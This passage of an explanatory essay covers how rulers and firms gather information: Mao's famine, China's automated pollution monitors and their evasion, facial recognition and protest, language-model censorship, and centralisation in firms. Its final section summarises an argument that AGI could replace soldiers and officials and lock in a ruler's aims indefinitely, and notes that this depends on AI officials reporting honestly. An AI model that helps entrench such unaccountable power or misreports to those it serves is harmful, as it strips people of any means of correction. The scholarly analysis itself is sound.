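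This assumes that Beijing would have helped if it had known, which is the point in dispute. A government that put exports and industry first would have shipped grain even if it had known. Beijing's decision to sow less grain is better evidence of ignorance, because leaders who expected a shortage would have had little reason to do so, whatever their priorities. Mao's later behaviour also suggests he did not trust what he heard. After the news from Xinyang, he asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Liu Shaoqi, the second most senior leader, turned against the Leap only after visiting his own home village in Hunan in 1961. Peasants there told him the disaster was three parts natural and seven parts man-made.

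Zhou argues that the leadership knew people were going hungry and carried on. In April 1958 a telephone report from the party's central office listed severe food shortages and unrest in 16 provinces and regions, including 1.3 million people without food in Anhui. That year nearly 24,000 people died in and around Luliang, a county in Yunnan where officials had forced villagers to build reservoirs on very little food. The province blamed corrupt local officials, and Mao replied that the province had learned its lesson, "turning disaster into a blessing". The provincial leader later became minister of public security.

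Dikötter goes further in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, quoting minutes of a March 1959 meeting at which Mao said it was better to "let half of the people die" so that the other half could eat their fill. In the review *A calamity made by man*, O'Neill calls the remark irrefutable proof that Mao condoned mass starvation. Other historians think Mao was speaking figuratively about industrial projects and arguing that China should drop half of them to finish the rest. Just before the remark, in a sentence O'Neill also quotes, Mao said that distributing resources evenly would ruin the Leap, and this fits projects at least as well as people.

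The archives may not settle the matter soon. Zhou Xun collected about a thousand documents and published 121 of them in *The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962* (Bernstein 2013). They come from provincial and local archives, so they are a better guide to what officials there wrote than to what Mao read and believed. In 2012 the authorities closed post-1949 files to historians.

Zhou's documents show that Beijing had heard of serious local famines by 1958. They are weaker evidence that Mao understood the national scale of the disaster in the winter of 1959–60, when starvation was at its worst. Ó Gráda calls his failure "culpable ignorance", which seems the best description. Mao had enough warning to order an independent count of the grain, but he punished the minister who questioned the figures instead.

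If Beijing did not know how little grain there was, an honest count in the autumn of 1959 could have saved millions of people. China exported enough grain in 1959 and 1960 to feed about 36 million people for a year at 1,871 calories a day. If Mao knew and put industry first, better information would have saved few people and could even have helped search squads find the last hidden food. Replacing officials' reports with sensors would therefore help prevent famine only if the ruler wanted to prevent it.

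### A free press and elections

The famine did not end Mao's rule. At a conference of seven thousand officials in January 1962, the party blamed the famine mainly on natural disasters and admitted only to some deaths in isolated districts. The party also let villagers punish local leaders. Mao faced criticism at the conference and withdrew from day-to-day management, but he regained control in the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, and led the party until he died in 1976.

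The economist Amartya Sen argued that no substantial famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press. Newspapers report hunger before it spreads, and elections give politicians a reason to act on the reports. A free press would have helped if Mao did not know about the famine, and elections would have mattered more if he knew and did not act. Sen mainly compared China with India, which had frequent famines under British rule but has had no famine on a similar scale since independence.

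The comparison does not prove that democracy explains the difference, since India's government also kept grain reserves and employed people on public works when harvests failed. Sen's main qualification is that democracy has done much less to prevent ordinary hunger, which kills people steadily and rarely makes the news. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze calculated that India had about 3.9 million more deaths a year than it would have had at China's normal death rate. Over eight years, these extra deaths outnumber those from China's entire famine.

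## China's digital monitoring of officials and citizens

China's leaders govern without a free press or competitive national elections, but since about 2000 they have built digital systems that collect some of the information these would provide. Some check whether local officials are telling Beijing the truth, and others help the police find and stop people who might protest. Success at one task does not guarantee success at the other, because the police work for the local governments that Beijing is trying to monitor.

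### Pollution readings that officials could not edit

In the 2000s Chinese cities had targets for "blue-sky days", on which air pollution stayed below a set limit, but city officials reported the readings themselves. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, checked the reported levels of PM10 (particles no more than 10 micrometres across) for a break at the limit, which would suggest that officials had lowered the readings on bad days to just below it. About half of cities showed such a break between 2001 and 2010. In 2008 the American embassy in Beijing began posting its own hourly readings of finer particles online, which usually showed worse pollution than the official figures.

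The central government then automated the monitoring stations, city by city, with deadlines from January 2013 to November 2014. Stations now sent their readings to Beijing and to public websites in real time, and software raised an alert if readings from neighbouring stations conflicted. Because the instruments that measured PM10 stayed the same, a jump in reported pollution on the day of the switch would most likely mean that officials had been underreporting it.

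Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, tested this at 654 stations with a regression discontinuity design, which compares readings just before and just after automation. Reported PM10 rose immediately by 35% and stayed higher. An earlier version (Greenstone and colleagues, 2020) reports that the stations were in 123 cities and that the jump was 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average reading after automation. Satellite measurements of haze did not jump, so the air itself had not suddenly got worse. Some cities could choose when to switch and might have picked a clean season to hide the change, but the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that switched exactly on their deadline.

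Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change. These two gases rarely affected a city's pollution score, so officials had less to gain by falsifying them. Under-reporting varied widely between cities. Of the 74 cities with enough data to study separately, 33 had clearly under-reported, 12 of them by more than 75 micrograms. Poorer and more polluted cities under-reported more. As with the harvests of 1958, Beijing could not have corrected the figures by adjusting them all by the same percentage.

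The false readings had also misled the public. Online searches for face masks tripled after automation, though part of the increase may have been because the government was also publicising the dangers of pollution then.

### Cleaner air around the monitors

Officials who could no longer alter pollution readings could still reduce pollution near the monitors. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, used satellite data to show that pollution close to automated monitors fell by 3.2% relative to areas farther away. People living nearby breathed cleaner air, but the readings became a worse guide to the rest of the city. He, Wang and Zhang describe a similar incentive with water monitors. A river station detects only pollution from upstream, so local officials had reason to be strict with factories just upstream and lenient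 with those just downstream.

Some officials went back to cheating. In Linfen, in the coal-producing province of Shanxi, officials and maintenance staff blocked the monitors' air inlets and sprayed water on the sensors, which lowered readings by 30–50%. The police detained 16 people, and a former director went to prison for two years. In *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, Turiel and Kaufmann compared government readings with those of American diplomatic missions in five cities from 2015 to mid-2017. In four of the cities, government stations reported systematically lower levels than the American missions did when pollution was high.

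In late 2016 the central government took about 1,500 air-quality monitoring stations out of local hands and hired six private firms to run them. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that local governments then bought significantly more from whichever firm was monitoring them. *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"* (Yang, 2026) reports that after a city signed a contract with its monitoring firm, pollution readings from its ground stations fell while satellite readings did not. The effect came from officials young enough to be promoted. By a rough estimate, collusion cancelled 65–130% of the reform's improvement in the cities concerned.

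Lin Yang doubts that the contracts prove collusion. A city might hire the firm because the firm was already working there. The satellite data cover squares 10 kilometres wide, so they could miss a real improvement around a monitor if the pollution had only moved a few kilometres. Yang also points out that local officials used to be able to cheat for free but may now have to award a contract in return, so even if Fisman and colleagues are right, the reform made cheating more expensive.

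### Complaints that stop halfway

A pollution monitor measures only the one thing Beijing chose in advance, while citizens can report problems that nobody thought to look for, as people did through the shogun's petition boxes. But somebody has to read what they write. "Concealing Corruption" (2018), by the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Kaiping Chen, uses internal messages between a Chinese agency that monitored online complaints and the senior officials it reported to. It compares the complaints citizens posted publicly with what the agency passed on.

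The agency tended to leave complaints of corruption out of its reports if they involved lower-level officials or people tied to those officials by patronage. It rarely falsified complaints or had them deleted from the internet. The posts were public, so the senior officials could have looked for them directly, but they had set up the agency because there were too many to read.

Software that sent every complaint directly to the top leadership would bypass the local officials who read complaints first, much as automation removed the local official who edited pollution readings. It would work less well if citizens expected their local government to find out who had complained. Pan and Chen's evidence also comes from only one monitoring agency, so it is better evidence of how concealment works than of how common it is.

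### Facial recognition and protest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 incidents of unrest in China (protests, demands and threats), reported by news media between 2014 and 2020, with local police contracts for facial-recognition software. When unrest in a prefecture rose by about 18 incidents (one standard deviation), the police signed 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter (0.20 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7 per quarter.

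Finding out whether the software reduced unrest was harder, because the places with the most unrest also bought the most software. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather. Certain combinations of rain, thunder and visibility make a protest more or less likely on a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, and the police cannot choose the weather. Leaving out the controls, they estimated

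*U* = *aW* + *bA* + *cWA*

Here *U* is unrest, *W* is how favourable the weather was to protest, and *A* is the amount of facial-recognition software the police had bought by the previous quarter. All three are measured in standard deviations from the average. The estimates of *a* and *c* were 0.92 and −0.23, so where police had an average amount of software, a rise of 1 in *W* raised unrest by 0.92. Where they had one standard deviation more than average, it raised unrest by 0.69, a quarter less. The reduction was more than half where police had bought both software and high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone made no clear difference.

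Facial recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools did not have the same effect, which counts against the explanation that rich or well-run cities might both buy more technology and have fewer protests. The size of the effect is uncertain, and the margin of error in the main version runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. The figures also depend on news reports, so they would mislead if police with better software were also better at keeping protests out of the news. Protesters who stay at home because of a thunderstorm are probably not the most determined ones, so the finding may not apply to those who are.

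Police forces that bought the software hired fewer people a year later, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. Within two years of winning their first police contract in a place with recent unrest, the software companies had produced about 49% more programs, including commercial ones. Police spending on repression therefore helped to pay for better technology, some of which the police could buy later.

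### Arrests in place of welfare

A government that does not know who might organise a protest can try to keep everyone content with welfare and public services. Suppose this costs a county 5 million yuan a year, and detaining a suspect costs 20,000. If the police can only narrow the possible organisers down to 1,000 people, detaining them all would cost 20 million, so welfare is cheaper. If surveillance narrows the list to 100, detention costs 2 million. Xu Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, used reasoning of this kind to predict that digital surveillance would lead to more arrests and less spending on public goods. (This is a different Xu from the one who studied British governors.)

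Xu tested the prediction on the Golden Shield Project, a police network that the Chinese government began funding in 2001. Its first phase linked population databases to internet surveillance and to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. About 40 prefectures finished it by 2005 and some 280 later. The second phase added street cameras, which about 660 pilot counties received in 2008, 2010 or 2012. Xu compared changes in counties after they got the systems with changes in other counties over the same years.

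| Outcome | Phase | Estimated difference in counties with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on police, prosecutors and courts | First | 4–12% higher |
| Welfare spending | First | 31 million yuan lower |
| Agricultural spending | First | 10 million yuan lower |
| Education spending | First | No clear difference |
| New political prisoners per year | Second | 0.1 higher, against an average of 0.13 |
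| Hospital beds | Second | 2% lower |

Spending on welfare and agriculture still rose in counties with the system, but more slowly than elsewhere. The result on prisoners is the most direct evidence of repression, and it holds when Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where arrests were most common, are excluded. It relies on lists from human rights groups, which must have missed many people. The spending results are weaker because they cover only two years after the first phase. The ministry had also given the 40 early prefectures awards for finishing, so they may have been unusually keen on policing, although their security spending had followed the same trend as other places' spending before they had the system.

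By 2017 the pilot counties were arresting no more activists than other counties. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most of them, or that people had learned to hide.

The system also made it easier for local officials to keep bad news from Beijing, so closer monitoring of citizens can leave the central government knowing less about its officials. If a person on the police blacklist for petitioning bought a ticket to the capital, the network alerted their local police, who could stop the journey. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou used the city's Covid app to similar effect. They turned the health codes red for more than a thousand people who had lost access to their savings in rural banks, which barred them from travelling or gathering to protest. The story spread online, and the authorities punished five officials.

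### What frightened people leave out

Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts argued in "The Authoritarian Data Problem" (2023) that repression also damages the data used to train AI. Censors delete critical posts, and frightened people stop writing them, so a system trained on what remains has few examples of real discontent. This is a new form of the dictator's dilemma, because the more people fear the government, the less its software can learn from what they say.

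Suppose 100 of every 1,000 residents oppose the government. At first, 60 opponents and 90 other residents post angry messages about officials, so someone who posts one has a 40% chance of being an opponent. After some arrests, only 5 opponents and 45 others still post. The chance falls to 10%, and officials who monitor posts no longer see the 55 opponents who stopped.

The problem is less serious for data that people cannot easily avoid producing. Cameras record people's faces regardless of their opinions, and travellers have to show an identity card to board a train. This may be why facial recognition can reduce protests even where software that judges opinions works badly. Censors can also train software on the posts they delete, although this doesn't help with posts that people were too afraid to write. Xu adds that a government can make its repression less visible, so that people have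 less reason to hide their views. The government would then lose some of the deterrence that public arrests provide.

According to Rutgers (2022), which hosted a talk by Xu, his later work found that digital surveillance and human informers both deter people from political activity, but people resist digital surveillance less because it intrudes less on their lives. It is also unclear how long surveillance affects people's behaviour. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, found that monitoring makes people more likely to follow everyday rules, but the effect fades as they get used to it and work out how likely they are to get caught.

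### The people behind the cameras

In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that China's surveillance depends more on organisation than on technology. The Communist Party has branches in villages, universities and companies, and the police use them to recruit informers. Pei estimates from local records that around 1% of the population, more than ten million people, act as informers. Police and neighbourhood officials also keep lists of people to watch, visit them at home and stay close to them before sensitive dates. Pei thinks technology has made this system more effective but could not replace it. In *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, Deng, Demes and Chen likewise describe the party under Xi as merging digital technology with its grassroots organisations.

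The best evidence against Pei's view is the fall in police hiring that Beraja and colleagues found, which suggests that software has replaced some patrol officers. But the police forces hired a larger share of desk officers to analyse the software's output, so people still did much of the work. An alert about a petitioner's train ticket is also useless unless an officer goes to the station. Much of Pei's evidence comes from years before language models could read and summarise reports, so it is a better guide to how China built its system than to how many people the system will need.

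### Language models in censorship and administration

Older censorship software searched for banned words, which people avoided with puns and homophones, but language models can classify text by its meaning. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked database of 133,000 examples of Chinese text for a language model to sort, with entries as recent as December 2024. The database included instructions to prioritise topics such as pollution, food safety, financial fraud and labour disputes. It also referred to "public opinion work", a term the government uses for censorship and propaganda, but nobody established who had built the database or whether the system was in use.

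The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that gets much of its money from governments, reported in *The Party's AI* (December 2025) that Chinese internet companies used AI for much of their censorship but still needed human reviewers for difficult cases. It also reported that police, courts and prisons were adopting AI tools, and described work on models for minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan, which the police have had trouble monitoring because few officers can read them.

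Officials' requests to foreign chatbots give some evidence of what they want. In October 2025 OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, said it had banned a user with apparent links to the Chinese government. The user had asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of the movements of Uyghurs and others considered high-risk. The proposal doesn't show that anyone built the system, but the system it describes closely resembles the ticket alerts of the Golden Shield Project.

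Local governments also use language models for office work. In February 2025 Futian, a district of Shenzhen, introduced 70 "digital employees" based on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. District officials claimed that the software cut the time needed to check documents by 90%. No independent study has tested this claim, and checking a document's format is much easier than checking whether its contents are true. The officials also assigned a human guardian to each digital employee. Under national guidelines issued that October, government offices should give such models a supporting role and guard against false output.

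Censorship may also make these models less useful to the officials who rely on them. Under a national standard that took effect in November 2025, developers of public chatbots should not collect training data from any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful, a category that includes many political statements. For a 2026 article in *PNAS Nexus*, Pan and Xu asked Chinese and foreign models more than a hundred questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused to answer more often and gave more inaccurate answers. The central government could build uncensored models for its own use, but a county official using an ordinary one may get answers that leave out much of the bad news about the country.

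### What nobody has shown about survival

None of these studies shows that digital monitoring has prolonged Communist Party rule. Beraja and colleagues say they do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI. Their data cover seven years in one country, with no change of regime. A regime with a 1% annual risk of falling would survive seven years 93% of the time, and cutting that risk to 0.5% through surveillance would raise the figure only to 97%. We therefore cannot tell from one country's survival over seven years whether surveillance reduced the risk.

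Comparing many countries gives more cases, and Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright reported in 2020 that dictatorships that survived between 2000 and 2017 used more digital repression, on average, than those that fell. But a rich, well-organised government can both afford more surveillance and survive for other reasons, so this difference doesn't show that digital repression kept regimes in power. *How Authoritarianism Transforms* mentions research on technology and regime duration but says the field needs more empirical studies.

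Surveillance did not prevent China's most serious recent protests, though it may have helped end them. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against Covid restrictions, and some in Shanghai called for Xi Jinping to resign. Police used phone data to trace participants, and the crowds did not return in large numbers. But the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, so the protests may have ended because people got much of what they wanted.

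Most dictators also face less danger from protest than from the insiders Svolik studied. Street cameras don't reveal what generals say to each other in private, and a security chief who controls the surveillance network could use it to watch the ruler's allies or the ruler himself. No study has measured whether digital monitoring makes a coup in China more or less likely.

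## Large firms as a test of whether information technology centralises decisions

Like a central government, a large firm's headquarters has to find out what distant branches are doing and get their managers to carry out its plans. Firms also offer many more cases to study than a single country such as China. Researchers can compare thousands of branches in the same year and measure who makes decisions, for instance by asking how much a plant manager may spend on a machine without approval from headquarters.

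But firms differ from states. Employees who dislike their orders can resign and join a competitor. A company that centralises badly loses customers to firms that don't. Courts will usually enforce a company's promises to its managers, which no court did for a Qing official. Plant managers also have no troops to use against headquarters. Firms are therefore better evidence of where decisions are best made than of how long a ruler can last.

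### Shorter journeys to headquarters

In 1986 Northwest Airlines opened a hub in Memphis and began direct flights from Boston. Until then, a Boston executive visiting a factory in Memphis had to change planes in Atlanta. *Proximity and Investment* (Giroud 2013) uses new routes like this one to test whether easier visits from headquarters change what happens at a plant. It compares 10,533 plants that gained a faster route with plants whose journey from headquarters had not yet changed, using American census data for 1977–2005.

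Investment rose by 8–9% at plants with a faster route. Their productivity, meaning output from the same labour, materials and equipment, rose by 1.3–1.4%. A booming city might attract both flights and investment, so Giroud controlled for anything that affected all plants in the same city or company that year. The result also held for routes that airlines opened as part of a merger or a new hub, which a single factory is unlikely to have caused. Saving less than an hour each way made no clear difference, while saving more than two hours raised investment by 15%.

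The effect was stronger in companies whose headquarters had few staff for the number of plants they oversaw, which suggests that executives' time was scarce. It was also stronger in the earlier years, before video calls and company networks offered other ways to keep in touch. But Giroud measured investment and productivity, not who made the decisions. Executives who could visit more often may have taken over decisions, or they may have trusted plant managers with more money.

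Closer contact can also show headquarters that a branch is not worth keeping. *Connectivity and Misallocation in Multi-Unit Firms* (Chauvin, Chauvin and Chaves, 2025) studied 3,938 Brazilian firms between 2000 and 2017. Normally about 95% of branches survived another year. A direct flight to headquarters lowered that rate by 12.6 percentage points, and the branches that survived employed 7.5% fewer production workers.

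Branches near headquarters closed more often, perhaps because headquarters staff could now fly out to serve those customers themselves. Job cuts were larger at distant branches, where Chauvin and colleagues think unmonitored managers had over-hired. They did not observe the over-hiring directly, so this explanation is less certain than the job losses. They also cite more direct evidence of centralisation from a French study, in which high-speed trains led companies to move support jobs from branches to headquarters.

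### Knowing the answer or asking for it

British envoys lost much of their independence after the telegraph let London answer their questions in time. Nurses have gained independence in recent decades because computers let them look up what only doctors used to know. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* that information technology, which makes it easier for people to find answers themselves, should be distinguished from communication technology, which makes it easier to ask someone else.

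Suppose a plant manager needs 10 hours a year to learn and keep up with one kind of problem, and 2 hours each time she refers one to headquarters. If such problems come up more than five times a year, she saves time by learning to handle them herself.

| | Hours to learn | Hours to ask | She handles problems that occur more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10 | 2 | 5 times a year |
| Software halves the time to learn | 5 | 2 | 2.5 times a year |
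| A company network halves the time to ask | 10 | 1 | 10 times a year |

Both technologies save time, but the software moves decisions to the manager while the network moves them to headquarters.

Bloom and colleagues tested this on manufacturers in the United States and seven European countries. They asked how much say plant managers had over investment, hiring, new products and sales. The main information tool they studied was enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which brings a company's records of orders, stocks, machines and finance into one system. The communication tool they studied was the intranet, a company's internal network.

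In the 2013 version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues estimate that managers had about 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy in firms with ERP and 0.19 less in firms with an intranet. A firm that installed both would leave its managers with about as much autonomy as before. Design software gave production workers more say over their own work, but the effect of intranets on these workers was too small to distinguish from chance.

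Firms that already trusted their managers might have been more likely to buy ERP. Bloom and colleagues therefore also used each plant's distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the leading ERP supplier, has its headquarters, because firms nearer to it were more likely to have the software. For intranets, they used differences in telephone regulation, which made networks more expensive in some countries. Both checks strengthened the results, though plants near Walldorf may differ from others in unmeasured ways. The opposite results for ERP and intranets are the most useful part of the finding, because both tools should have reduced managers' autonomy if technology mattered mainly by letting headquarters check on them.

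The number of computers per worker had no clear effect on centralisation, presumably because computers help both local managers and headquarters. AI also helps both, since a language model can explain a tax rule to a plant manager and summarise her reports for headquarters.

### Cookies and supermarket shelves

Some companies have used computers mainly to move decisions to the centre. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe a system that Mrs. Fields Cookies built in the 1980s to forecast how many customers each shop would have. It then told the manager when to mix dough, which cookies to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, who co-founded the company, said, "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level."

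Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, by satellite in 1987. By 1991 its software was automatically generating each store's orders from that store's sales. Managers in Bentonville, not store managers, decided what each store would stock and how much of it.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig picked these two companies because they illustrate the argument, and both sold standard goods in similar shops. Their broader evidence is less direct. The four largest American retailers' share of retail sales has risen from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40% today. Firms that invest heavily in information technology also tend to grow, mainly in sales rather than staff. But a firm can grow while leaving decisions to its branches, and most of this growth came before language models.

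Centralising knowledge can raise total output and still leave the local partner worse off. In an example from Brynjolfsson and Benzell, a wholesaler needs a retailer who knows the local customers. Each gets half of what they earn together, so neither works as hard as would be best for both. They share a surplus of 6, or 3 each (the original figures are multiplied by 32 to give whole numbers). Software then lets the wholesaler predict demand as well as the retailer can. The wholesaler no longer has to bargain, so it hires the retailer and pays him just enough to compensate for his effort. The surplus rises to 8, and the wholesaler keeps all of it.

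### When central ownership produces more

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model extends this reasoning to a headquarters with many local managers. Each manager runs a shop and decides how much effort to put into things no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. She puts in more effort if she owns the shop, because she could run it alone if talks with headquarters broke down. If only she has the local knowledge, she should own the shop, since headquarters could do nothing with the shop without her. This restates, in terms of ownership, Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot.

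AI can weaken that case by turning what she knows into data. Headquarters can then own both the shop and the knowledge needed to run it, and the choice depends on four quantities:

- *N* is the number of shops.
- *K* is the number of shops whose information headquarters can process.
- *λ* is the gain from joint direction. It shows how many times more valuable extra effort becomes when headquarters directs the shops together, so a value of 1 means no gain.
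- *α* is local autonomy, the share of the value of her effort that a manager could secure without headquarters.

If the shops are alike, central ownership is better whenever

*λ* > (*N* ÷ *K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1) ÷ (*N* − 1))

The formula compares managers' total incentives under the two arrangements. Under central ownership, only the *K* shops that headquarters can process benefit from joint direction, so the total is *Kλ*. Under local ownership, each of the *N* managers has an incentive of 1 from working with headquarters, plus *α*(*N* + 1) ÷ (*N* − 1) from being able to operate without it. With 100 shops and an *α* of 0.2, the local total is about 120. If headquarters can process only ten shops, central ownership matches that total only if joint direction makes effort in each of them about twelve times as valuable.

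| Shops that headquarters can process, out of 100 | *λ* must exceed, if *α* is 0.2 | If *α* is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 | 16.1 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| 50 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 80 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

AI could therefore make central ownership worthwhile by raising *K*, even if joint direction became no more valuable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that people reason consciously at about 60 bits a second, whereas by 2025 some language models could take in a couple of thousand pages at once. But understanding what a page implies for a hundred shops takes more than reading it, so *K* may have risen much less than the amount of text a model can read.

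The requirement at low values of *K* is probably too strict, because the model lets headquarters own either every shop or none. A real company could take over the ten shops it can handle and leave the other ninety to franchisees. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may still be better when *λ* falls short, for example if headquarters' own investments matter a lot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not estimate *λ* or *K* for any real firm.

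The model compares total economic surplus and leaves out most of what decides whether a government survives, including rebellion, succession and the fear of reporting bad news. A province that produces more under central direction may still want to break away, as Spanish America did while its revenue was growing.

### What would keep decisions local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons why some decisions would stay local. People still notice much that nobody records, such as a customer's expression or the feel of a piece of cloth. AI tends to do worse on rare cases because it has few examples to learn from, and mistakes in rare cases can do the most harm. Local managers may also have an advantage during upheavals, when old data are a poor guide. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these advantages to shrink as AI improves. They assume very capable AI, which was the premise of the volume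 they were writing for.

Laws could keep decisions local even where central control would be more efficient. Competition authorities can block mergers, privacy rules can stop companies from pooling data, and licensing rules can require a human doctor or pilot. People may also prefer a human judge. These limits constrain a company more than they constrain a dictator, who can change the law.

A signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel halfway round the world through optical fibre. That delay is too short to affect how a government runs a province, but distance would still matter for decisions that have to be made in milliseconds, such as steering a drone in combat.

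Delays between planets are much longer. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig put the round trip between Earth and Mars at about 4.3 to 21 minutes, but this looks like the one-way time. McBrayer, Chai and Judd, in *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, calculate for NASA that a signal can take about 22 minutes one way, so an astronaut might wait 44 minutes for an answer. Even at their closest, the planets are about 55 million kilometres apart and light takes three minutes each way, so a round trip cannot take only 4.3 minutes.

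A reply from Mars would arrive within 44 minutes, much faster than London could get one from India by the cable of 1870. About every 26 months the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and McBrayer and colleagues estimate that this would disrupt communication for around twelve days on average, depending on the radio frequency. A relay spacecraft could carry signals around the Sun, adding about five minutes each way. A settlement on Mars would have to handle its own emergencies, but a government on Earth could still decide its budget and laws. A settlement around the nearest star, more than four light years away, would wait over eight years for a reply, several times longer than a viceroy in Lima did.

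### AI in the branch office

The economist Avi Goldfarb, the conference discussant for Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's paper, argued that AI could just as well move decisions away from headquarters. Headquarters has hard-to-explain knowledge of its own, about marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already spells out much of what a local manager does. *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* gives the example of a restaurant owner who uses AI to forecast demand and manage stock, tasks that once required a large company. She may no longer need headquarters if AI can copy its expertise.

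This depends on whether she can get AI that is about as good. Goldfarb expects AI to spread quickly, as personal computers and mobile phones did, and notes that 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024. But even with the same software, she would see only her own sales, while Walmart can compare sales in thousands of stores. She could sell through a platform such as Amazon or Shopify, which provides some of that information and leaves most business decisions to her but sets the terms.

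Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can also flow from headquarters to local decision-makers, but they think central direction will still prevail where local decisions depend heavily on each other. The disagreement is partly about whether to measure centralisation within each firm or across the economy. Both sides mention Sam Altman's prediction of a billion-dollar company with one employee. Such a company would be completely centralised internally, but an economy with a million of them would be less centralised than one with a few giant firms.

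A 2025 study of generative AI at work gives some support to each side. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support workers whose company gave them an AI assistant trained on past conversations. It suggested replies based on what the best workers did. Workers solved 15% more problems an hour on average, and novices gained the most. The company had turned its best workers' know-how into software it owned, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume in their model. It then used the software to help junior staff answer customers themselves, which is closer to what Goldfarb expects.

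Goldfarb also cites a 2025 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave product-development problems to employees of Procter & Gamble. Individuals using AI did as well as two-person teams without it. This result could allow smaller firms to compete, or allow a large firm to produce the same ideas with fewer people. Neither study measured which decisions employees could make without permission, so neither shows whether AI had centralised authority.

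### One AI agent or several

If AI systems eventually make most of a company's decisions, the company could rely on one system that has all its information or on many that each handle a part. In slides for the same conference, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig responded to the argument that AI can empower branches with evidence that single AI agents often beat complicated groups of agents. They cited a 2025 study by Mert Cemri and colleagues, which found that groups of language-model agents frequently failed to outperform one well-designed agent. Another study, by Xuan-Phi Nguyen and colleagues, found that a single agent did better than several at searching for information.

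Other results from the same year are less favourable to the single agent. In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a lead agent directing several helpers scored about 90% higher than one agent on its internal test of research tasks, though the group used far more computing. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Yubin Kim and colleagues, compared different arrangements of agents on the same tasks. A coordinator with several agents under it did about 81% better than one agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts. On planning tasks where each step depended on the last, every multi-agent arrangement did 39–70% worse than a single agent.

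More agents therefore seem to help when they can work separately, much as Diocletian's co-emperors could fight on separate frontiers. But authority within a group of agents can still be centralised. In Anthropic's system, and in the arrangement that did best on financial analysis, one agent acted as a headquarters, assigning the work and combining the results. Kim and colleagues also tested agents that dealt directly with each other, and these were slightly better than the centrally coordinated ones at navigating websites. All these tests used short tasks that researchers could score, so they are weak evidence about running a company for years. They also used models from 2025, and groups might have less advantage over a stronger single agent.

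## The argument that AI could replace the people a ruler depends on

A dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out his orders, and any of them may refuse or help a rival. Most of the dictators in Svolik's study lost power to insiders like these. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could end this dependence. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They think an institution with AGI could pursue almost any aim for millions of years. This would be an example of lock-in, where important features of society become very unlikely to change for a very long time.

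They begin with four things that have made past governments fall or change course.

| Source of instability | Example | How AGI might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Defeat in war ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years | One government, or several acting together, dominates the world |
| Ageing and death | A new leader drops his predecessor's policies | AI systems don't age, and spare copies survive accidents |
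| Social and technological change | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | No invention helps outsiders enough to overtake a dominant institution |
| Internal rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or let it happen | AI does the soldiers' work, and the ruler can make as much of it as he needs |

The four do not include slow messages or overworked officials, although Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say their list is not exhaustive. They think administering the whole world is manageable, since China's government already administers almost a fifth of the world's people. If each official supervised ten others, this would take at most one more layer of officials. But Beijing has received false pollution readings from its own cities. A world government would have the same problem unless its AI officials reported honestly, so the argument depends on whether they would serve a ruler more faithfully than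 people do.

### Preserving the ruler's aims

When a ruler dies, his successors have to guess what he would have done about problems he never faced. Written instructions help only a little, because their writers can't explain how they apply to new cases. Nobody can ask the writers of the Bible about a new technology, for example. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing a ruler's aims in an AI system that has discussed many difficult cases with him, or in a computer copy of his brain if that becomes possible. His government could start the system when a new dilemma arose, ask for a judgement and shut it down again.

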